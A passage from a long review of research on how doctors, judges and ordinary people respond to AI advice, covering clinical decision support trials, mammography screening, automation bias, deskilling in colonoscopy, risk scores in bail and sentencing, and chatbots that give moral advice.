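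Better notes may also overstate how much the officers' decisions improved, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The researchers found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how often they newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some prescribing did change, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

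The main obstacle seems to have been that officers did not act on good advice. The family doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. Of the other 716 responses, at least 521 did not follow the advice in full, because only 195 of the 1,000 did. This fits the reluctance to take correct advice that Berger and colleagues found.

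*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports less reassuring results from 1,469 visits with an earlier version of the tool. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they were not accepting everything the model recommended. But it made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations, more than half, appeared in the officers' final notes. In 118 visits, officers using the tool fully removed a risk that had been in their first notes, so there were fewer than two helpful changes for every harmful one.

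The Kenyan trial is the best evidence so far on whether a language model helps doctors' patients. It suggests that GPT-4o modestly improved what officers wrote down and perhaps what they decided, but did not make them faster, and that it helped patients only slightly or not at all. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that would help less if officers still left so much good advice unused.

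### Fewer readings of each mammogram

Image-reading software has a better record on saving labour. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which software scores each image for risk, sends most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marks suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the system cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

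Some of those extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, in a trial of almost 106,000 women. That is roughly 82 cases against 93, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" goes beyond that result.

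The time saved came mainly from dropping many of the second readings, rather than from hurrying the radiologists. A hospital can therefore screen faster without rushing radiologists' judgements, if the software is good at choosing which images need a second reader.

Other tools may barely change doctors' decisions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from specialists' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The study could have missed a small effect, but the specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot's conclusions.

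### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when a language model gives doctors bad advice. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

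Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of 18 points. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect doctors' performance in the other three, the differences in the cases with errors were about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

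Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole fall to automation bias, but the trial had no group of doctors working without AI. The comparison group had correct advice in those three cases, which may have raised their scores above what they would have achieved alone. Some of the 37 points may therefore come from help that the other doctors did not get, rather than from right answers they abandoned. The trial shows that the quality of the advice had a large effect on trained doctors who were free to ignore it, but it cannot show how many errors the advice caused.

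Wrong recommendations were also much more common than in the Kenyan clinics. If 4% of recommendations were wrong instead of half, doctors who were just as easily misled by them would make between one and two fewer correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Staff on any one ward would find this hard to notice, and many hospitals using the same model would make the same mistakes.

### Detection after months of routine use

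A doctor who decides well with a tool may get worse at deciding without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They examined colonoscopies done without the software, and compared the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after the software was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this share fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

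One explanation is that doctors search less thoroughly when they expect a machine to point out growths. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had such software. But the Polish study had no comparison group of doctors working without the software over the same months, so other changes in that time, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could have lowered detection.

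Data from Norway give an idea of how much the mix of patients matters. In the first two phases of Pedersen and colleagues' trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. For a change in the mix alone to produce a six-point fall, about 22 in every hundred patients would have to move from the first group to the second. A change that large would probably be noticed, but several smaller ones could add up, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

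Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they no longer had it.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the others. Both groups spent longer inspecting the bowel when they used it. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Of the thirteen doctors, six found polyps less often at the end, five more often, and two about as often.

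Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland was temporary. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they were using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. This is plausible, but their results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

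If doctors' skills do fade, a hospital that makes the software routine and never schedules practice without it shares responsibility with the doctor who misses a growth when the system fails.

### Measuring how people change with use

Wang and Baiocchi argue that most trials are badly suited to detecting changes in how people behave after repeated use. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this possibility. A doctor may come to accept everything the software recommends, grow tired of its alerts and ignore them, or learn when it is reliable. A trial in which each doctor uses the tool for an hour does not measure these changes.

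They propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose that after some months, doctors with different histories had these chances of being right about today's patient.

| Use of the tool until today | Tool available today? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 70% |
| Never | Yes | 80% |
| Always | Yes | 76% |
| Always | No | 65% |

- The immediate effect is what the tool does for someone who has never had it before: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
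- The habituation effect is what long use adds or takes away while the tool is available: 76 − 80 = −4.
- The global effect compares always having the tool with never having it: 76 − 70 = +6. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is what long use does to unaided decisions: 65 − 70 = −5. A negative value means that people have lost skill.

A one-off trial would show a gain of 10 points, but a hospital that adopted the tool would end up with a gain of 6. Many trials decide at random for each patient whether the doctor sees the advice, which can be even more misleading. If partial use changed doctors as much as constant use, such a trial would compare 76% with 65% and show a gain of 11 points, because its doctors, when unassisted, would already be worse than doctors who had never used the tool.

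To separate the four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some doctors to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. The rest would gain or lose it partway through, at different times. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules in total. This design requires many doctors, because those who switch partway contribute less to the main comparison between always having the tool and never having it.

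The Polish and Norwegian researchers both tried to measure the skilling effect, but neither team had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The Kenyan trial kept its two groups apart for almost three months, so it measured the global effect over that time, but it could not show whether officers were getting better or worse at using the tool. Wang and Baiocchi designed their method for software that gives one fixed kind of recommendation and does not change during the trial. But companies replace language models often, so a doctor's habits may form around one model and persist with the next.

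### Blame for disagreeing with the machine

Fear of being sued may also change how doctors use advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if AI had found it. In the team's later work, according to Penn State, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the radiologist's reading than when it had disagreed.

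Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who sees a warning has more information than one who doesn't, and a careful person would look again. But jurors hear only about the warning that proved right, not about the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged the radiologist less severely when Bernstein and colleagues told them how often the AI was wrong.

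Following bad advice from an AI system seems to give doctors some protection from liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and whose treatment then harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In every version, a dose of chemotherapy harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

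| Judged by | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's opinion. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.42 points whether the dose was standard or unusual, although the patient suffered the same harm. For German doctors, the effect was largest when the dose was unusual, where the AI's agreement raised their rating by 0.76 points, to the level of standard care. These differences are fairly small, since individual ratings typically varied by about a point and a half, and people answering an online survey have not heard witnesses or argued with other jurors. But ratings were higher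 with the AI's agreement in all six comparisons, although not every difference was statistically significant.

If doctors are blamed twice as much for being wrong after overriding the software as for being wrong after following it, they could end up following advice they think is probably wrong. For example, a doctor who thinks the software has a 60% chance of being wrong expects 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units of blame from overriding it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from following it. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would override the software only when more than two-thirds sure it was wrong. If either mistake would harm the patient equally, the patient would want the doctor to override it whenever it was more likely wrong than right.

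Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes the same argument in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, saying that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". But the experiments tested jurors and did not measure whether doctors give in to this pressure. The Kenyan officers often disregarded red alerts, so either they felt little pressure or other considerations outweighed it.

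Hospitals could reduce the pressure by recording how often the software is wrong and making the figures available in court. Radiologists can also protect themselves by reading a scan twice. In a later experiment by the same team, 53% of mock jurors held the radiologist liable after two readings, a smaller share than after one. If the first reading is done before the radiologist sees the software's result, it also provides an unassisted baseline. But reading every scan twice uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

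## Judges given risk scores

Many American courts now give judges a risk score, which helps them predict whether an offender will commit another crime but not decide what punishment the offender deserves. Releasing a thief who steals again is not necessarily a mistake, unlike overlooking a tumour on a scan. The judge may have underestimated the risk, or may have foreseen it and still thought that prison was more than the thief deserved.

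### What goes into a score

A risk score is usually a sum of points for facts that were associated with reoffending or missed court dates in past cases. A Virginia state commission built its score for nonviolent crimes by studying what predicted a new felony conviction among 1,500 past offenders within three years of their return to the community. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the points depend on the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, which is more than the 9 points added for having been behind bars five or more times as an adult.

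The judge sees a cover sheet with a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". An official ticks the box if the offender's total risk score is below a cutoff, and the judge may then divert the person from prison or jail, usually to probation or a shorter term. The commission set the cutoff to select the lowest-scoring quarter of offenders because the legislature wanted to divert that many. The score ranks people by risk but doesn't give anyone's chance of reoffending.

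Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which relies on age and criminal history, in bail decisions. It gives separate scores for the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free, or release on a signed promise to return.

These tools predict better than chance, but not by much. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI and judges, cites accuracy figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for bail tools. The figure is the chance that a random person who got into trouble had a higher score than a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In Virginia, people in the top tenth of scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than those in the bottom tenth, but the score explained less than 2% of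 the variation in who reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model from similar records, and it did little better.

### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge made the decision in every case, and the researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see the PSA scores and recommendation.

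Judges who saw the recommendation made the choice it favoured in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who had not seen it. Seeing it may therefore have changed only about six decisions in a hundred.

To find out whether those changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to define a correct decision. They counted a decision as correct if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would get into trouble if released without it, or didn't demand it from someone who would stay out of trouble.

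Nobody sees how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't infer that behaviour from records of similar people whom judges released, because a judge may have demanded cash for a reason missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo.

Random assignment solves the problem for a comparison between judges with and without scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group contains 1,000 cases.

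| | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 610 |
| Released, got into trouble | 150 | 130 |
| Had to pay cash bail, behaviour without it unknown | 250 | 260 |

Because the researchers formed the groups at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges with scores released 10 more of these people, so they must have needlessly demanded cash from 10 fewer. They also released 20 fewer people who then got into trouble. The scores would have prevented 30 errors per thousand cases, although nobody could say how many errors remained in either group.

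In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly change either kind of error, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The interim data covered about 40% of the trial's cases, and a rough calculation suggests that an improvement of three or four errors per hundred cases could have gone undetected. Judges may also have applied what they learned from the scores to cases without them, which would have hidden some of the effect. The definition of an error also treats cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if bail would not have prevented the crime.

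### Replacing the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if courts had always followed the PSA recommendation. No group in the trial did this, so they could calculate only a range of results. Even at the favourable end of that range, following the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did. They also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Its decisions would also have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judges' did, and its overall error rate was higher.

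Much of this gap may come from where officials set the cutoff. The PSA formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges demanded it in about 25%. If 5% of the people arrested would commit a violent crime if released, roughly the share who did so in the data, then even with perfect forecasts, demanding cash from 36 of every 100 people would be needless for at least 31. At the judges' rate of 25, it would be needless for at least 20. Moving the cutoff would shrink this difference without making the forecasts more accurate.

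Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than needless cash bail might accept the harsher policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied the weight given to needless cash bail from a hundredth to a hundred times the weight of a harmful release. They found no weight at which the PSA did better than the judges, although at low weights they could not tell which was better. The comparison with Llama 3 is less informative about AI in general, because the model was instructed to require cash if the risks were "too high", without a definition of that term, and newer models are much more capable.

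### Virginia's judges responded, but prison numbers did not fall

Virginia introduced its risk score for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac compared very similar defendants who scored just below and just above the cutoff for diversion from jail or prison. Those just above it, who were not recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Judges clearly paid attention to the score, though they diverted only 44% of the people recommended for diversion.

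Yet the share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the score was introduced, and found that judges had become more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward those with high ones. Judges apparently took an unchecked box as a warning, although the commission had intended the tool only to divert people from prison.

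No measure showed a convincing fall in crime, although judges were now imprisoning riskier people, which should have prevented some offences. In the main comparison, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Other measures gave slightly different results.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that a 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. If judges had always followed this default, the share of these people released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a few years had fallen below 63%.

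### Leniency to the young as an error or a value

Virginia's judges departed from the score most clearly for young defendants. They diverted people under 23 about 6 or 7 percentage points more often than older people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, whether or not the person's box was ticked.

Suppose a state has 100 prison places, and its judges must choose between imprisoning 100 young defendants, each with a 20% chance of reoffending, and 100 older ones, each with a 10% chance. If the only aim is to prevent reoffending during the sentences, the judges should imprison the young defendants. About 10 of the older ones would then reoffend. If the judges imprison the older defendants instead, about 20 of the young ones would reoffend. By this standard, leniency toward the young is an error that leads to about ten extra crimes.

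But a sentence also reflects how much blame a person deserves. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, because young people are more impulsive and more easily swayed by friends. A judge who holds this view can accept the forecast and still send the older thief to prison. The score counts youth only as a reason to expect more crime, so it can't help the judge decide how much youth should reduce the punishment.

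Accuracy figures can't show whether a judge diverted a defendant from prison because he underestimated the risk or because he accepted it. For example, two judges might normally imprison anyone with more than a 15% chance of reoffending. Each sees 100 young defendants whose true chance is 20%. The first judge wrongly believes it is 12% and diverts them all. The second knows it is 20% but also diverts them all, because he imprisons young defendants only if their chance is above 30%. About 20 defendants reoffend in each court, so the judges' records are identical, but better information would change only the first judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A decision reflects aims that the researcher has not measured, so it does not reveal the judge's forecast.

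We can't even conclude from the figures that leniency was the less accurate choice. Diverting all 100 young defendants is the right decision for the 80 who don't reoffend, and imprisoning them all is right for only 20. Preferring prison therefore requires a moral judgement about how much worse a new felony is than a needless imprisonment. A judge who imprisons anyone with at least a 15% risk of reoffending is willing to imprison up to 85 people needlessly to stop 15 from reoffending, or nearly six for each one stopped. With a cutoff of 30%, the judge would accept at most 70 for every 30, or a little over two for each one.

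One way to distinguish the two judges is to tell them the true risk and see who changes their decisions. Virginia came close to doing this statewide when it gave judges risk scores. Young defendants' likelihood of going to jail or prison then rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed the tool completely, so the actual change was about a quarter of that.

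The judges' continued leniency toward young defendants is the clearest case so far of people keeping their prior values when using a tool. Those values were on record before the tool, because American law had long treated the young more leniently and every state has a separate justice system for juveniles. The judges did use the score in other respects. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the score as "suggestive of alternative objectives". In their simulations, following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

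### Could it have been habit?

A sceptic could say that judges carried on as before and that youth provides a respectable excuse, and there is some evidence for this. In a survey cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One said, "I also don't go to psychics." The score's influence also declined. Judges diverted between 45% and 50% of people with a ticked box in the early years, and between 35% and 40% later.

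Habit and inattention, however, do not easily explain all of the judges' leniency toward young defendants. If they did, the judges who used the score most should have been much less lenient. Stevenson and Doleac identified these judges, imprecisely, as the half whose sentences changed most at the cutoff. Their treatment of young defendants became harsher by about as much as in the state as a whole, which was still far less than the tool implied.

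Judges may also have ignored scores out of political caution. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and a notorious crime by a released offender can damage a judge's career. Caution could explain why judges imprisoned so many people whose box was ticked, but not why they were lenient to young people with high scores, which was riskier for their careers.

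Judges may also have believed that prison makes young people more likely to commit crimes later. This is a prediction, not a value judgement, and Stevenson and Doleac could partly test it. Defendants who scored just above the cutoff, and so were imprisoned more often than those just below it, were less likely to face a new felony charge over the next three years and over the next seven. The results for defendants under 23 were in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive. A judge in Virginia could therefore defend leniency better on the grounds of blame than by claiming that it prevented crime.

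The judges' discretion also allowed a racial disparity, which is much harder to defend. Among people with high scores, judges diverted black defendants about 3 percentage points less often than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Among the judges who responded most to the tool, the gap between black and white defendants widened after its introduction. A pattern that persists after judges start using a tool therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a considered value.

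Judges' written reasons could help show whether they were acting on principle or out of habit. Virginia's judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the official guidelines, and diverting someone with an empty box would usually fall outside them. The case for principle would be stronger if judges regularly cited immaturity for young defendants with high scores and applied the same reasoning to black and white defendants. But many sentences came from plea bargains, so some of the leniency probably began with prosecutors.

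### Modest effects so far

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk-scoring tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They also find little sign of automation bias among judges, who often override the recommendations. The puzzle solvers, by contrast, adopted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason for the difference is that judges already had a settled way of deciding these cases, and a tick in a box gave them little reason to abandon it.

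The evidence is still thin. In a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, imprisonment and reoffending were somewhat lower where courts used risk-scoring tools, but more than half of the studies were rated as having a serious risk of bias. The Dane County trial was the first randomised trial in real courts. Nearly all the research is American. Most of the tools are simple points systems, so a better model might have a larger effect.

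Judges who often override an algorithm do not necessarily make good decisions when they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, in which a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were more likely to detain people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the less successful judges were more likely to detain people who lived in another state, which was a weak predictor of misconduct.

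### Giving reasons for a score with secret workings

Judges have to explain the sentences they choose. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) considered whether a judge can do this after seeing a risk score that nobody in court can fully examine. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and gave him consecutive sentences that included six years in confinement.

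Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats its method of weighing the facts as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores.

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.
- The score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community.
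- The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence.
- The report containing the score must warn the judge in writing that its workings are secret, that it describes groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest it may overrate the risk of minority offenders, that nobody has checked it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

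The court called COMPAS "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because it addresses only the risk of reoffending and the need for treatment, while sentences also serve other purposes, including retribution and deterrence. The same reasoning applies to Virginia's young defendants.

Wisconsin lets judges use a low score to divert someone who would otherwise go to prison, which is hard to reconcile with its rule against using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison. In Virginia, judges who were told whom to divert became harsher to everyone else. Wisconsin judges could easily do the same without ever citing a high score as a reason.

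The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered Loomis's objection to secrecy by saying that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading. If the number of arrests had been wrong, he could have corrected it, but he could not have found out how much difference the correction made or checked whether arrests were given the right weight in the score.

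The weights also matter to a judge who wants to treat youth as a reason for leniency. Virginia publishes its points, so a judge there can see that 13 points come from age and disregard them when deciding how much blame someone deserves. With COMPAS, a judge can't tell how much of a high score comes from youth and how much from the criminal record. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

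A judge can sometimes give a good reason for relying on a tool without understanding how it works. Courts could accept a score much as doctors accept a blood test, if a public study showed how often people in the state with that score reoffended. The judge could then cite that rate and explain how much weight it deserved. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, there was no such study for Wisconsin, so the judge could not give this kind of reason. Justice Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that a judge who considers such a tool must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

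The requirement for independent reasons helps less than it seems to. If the other factors fully justify the sentence, the score should have made no difference, and if it did make one, the stated reasons leave out part of what produced the sentence. The trial judge later said that Loomis would have received exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but he was defending his own decision and had no record of what he would have done without the score.

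Judges could create that record by writing down a provisional sentence and their reasons before they see the score. If they changed the sentence afterwards, they would have to explain why, and an appeal court could see how the score had affected it. The judge would still be responsible for the sentence, but not for the cutoff, which the legislature and its commission set in Virginia.

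## People who take moral advice from machines

Philosophers have proposed software to help with the moral questions that a risk score leaves to the judge, and many people already ask chatbots such questions. When moral advice changes someone's mind, there is usually no later event, like a new crime or a missed tumour, to show whether the change was helpful or harmful.

### Two designs for a moral adviser

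*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would take a user's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those criteria. People often fall short of their own standards through bias or a lack of time and information. Someone who cares about the environment, for example, might throw a cup into the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. Users who couldn't state their principles would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers. Others could choose a ready-made version, such as one designed with the help of Catholic experts.

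Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that a machine that bases its moral advice on users' own values gives them too little to do. After choosing their values, users only have to accept or reject each recommendation, and they need not understand how it follows from those values. They would also have little reason to question their initial values. If the machine stopped working, they might decide no better than they did before using it.

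Lara and Deckers propose software that asks questions instead. The user gives a first answer and has the final word. In between, the assistant checks the facts behind the answer, asks what the user's words mean, points out contradictions and warns a user who is too tired or hungry to decide well. It never recommends a choice, although it can advise on how to carry out a choice the user has made. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus said that nobody had developed this assistant commercially. However, people can now ask an ordinary chatbot to behave roughly this way.

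### A colleague's mistake

Suppose a nurse sees a colleague give a patient twice the prescribed dose of a drug. The patient is unharmed, and the colleague asks her to keep quiet. A simple version of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could score each option from 0 to 10 on each of her values, multiply each score by the weight she gives that value, and add up the results, though they do not give a formula themselves.

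| | Patient safety (weight 0.5) | Loyalty (weight 0.3) | Honesty (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the error | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Speak to the colleague privately | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Say nothing | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.4 |

The adviser recommends reporting the error within seconds of being asked. It would give the same advice when the user was tired or when the question was about a colleague she disliked. It applies her existing values faster and more consistently than she could.

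However, the recommendation is only as reliable as the weights. If she moved a tenth of the total weight from safety to loyalty, reporting and speaking privately would tie at 6.2, and few people know their own priorities that precisely.

With the Socratic assistant, the nurse speaks first. She might say she will keep quiet because nobody was harmed and she is loyal to her colleagues. The assistant could ask whether a risk of harm counts as harm, whether she knows how often such errors recur, and whether she would keep quiet for someone she disliked. She might realise that what she called loyalty was partly a wish to be liked. She might also come to think that the patient has a right to know about the overdose, though that right was not among her three values.

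This takes longer, and two nurses who started with the same values could reach different conclusions. But because the user answers first, the conversation also records her unassisted judgement and some of her reasons, which can serve as a baseline.

### Reflective equilibrium

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that their adviser could also lead people to revise their values, because some of its advice would be hard to accept. For example, a man tells it that he wants to do as much good as possible, and it advises him to give half his income to charity. If he is reluctant, he might decide that he is being selfish and give the money. Or he might decide that his principle is too demanding, change it to require help only when he can bear the cost, and give a third.

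In this process, a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a goal philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, they do this within one moral outlook, such as utilitarianism. In the wide version, they also weigh that outlook against its rivals, so the man might give up utilitarianism.

Reflective equilibrium can also test whether a revised value is still a person's own. The nurse's new belief that patients have a right to know passes if it fits her other judgements, for instance that she would want to be told herself, and if she still holds it after hearing the best case against it. Pugh and colleagues used a similar test of fit for values changed by brain stimulation.

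The test is weaker when the software has shaped the process. The man could reach equilibrium by giving half his income or by giving a third. If the software nudged him towards one of these, his beliefs would still fit together and he would pass. The wide version gives more protection, as long as some of the rival views come from outside the software.

### Mistaken principles and leading questions

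An adviser that works from the user's principles would serve an egoist as efficiently as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore add filters to stop it from ever advising killing or stealing. They would consult a panel of moral experts about the filters, so some of the values would come from the panel. They also reject moral relativism and hope that the software would eventually move people towards more objective moral codes, as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". It would then be doing more than working out what the user's principles imply.

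Questions can steer people too. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?", which will push some users towards the majority view. An assistant that asked the nurse about the patient's rights, but not about her colleague's family, would push her towards reporting. Lara and Deckers say the software would need algorithms to keep it from favouring particular values, but they do not explain how these would work.

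They also expect the assistant to persuade people better than a human could, and write that it "can make us accept new values" by showing how strong the arguments for them are. That is a benefit if the arguments are good, but if they are bad, a user may find a series of questions harder to resist than a recommendation, because there is no stated opinion to disagree with.

### Experiments on moral influence

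*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment on how a chatbot's advice influences moral judgement. ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save others, and the researchers showed its statements to people facing such dilemmas. The experiment had 767 participants, according to bidt, a German research institute. Their answers moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

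Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants said ChatGPT's advice had not influenced them. Many of them may have been right, since advice can sway some people and not others. But Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimated its effect overall.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether such influence lasts. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged twenty dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks later they judged the dilemmas a third time, without help.

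In half the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good. In the other half, it does not, so both kinds of ethics reject it. Let i be the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first half and c the share in the second. The standard formulas for this method are

concern for outcomes, U = c − i

concern for rules, D = i / (1 − U)

The division by 1 − U reflects an assumption that people rely on rules only when concern for outcomes has not decided their answer. Someone who rejects 90% of acts that do little good and 60% of acts that do a lot has U = 0.3 and D = 0.86. If the 60% falls to 40%, U rises to 0.5 and D drops only to 0.8. The method can therefore distinguish growing concern for outcomes from fading respect for rules.

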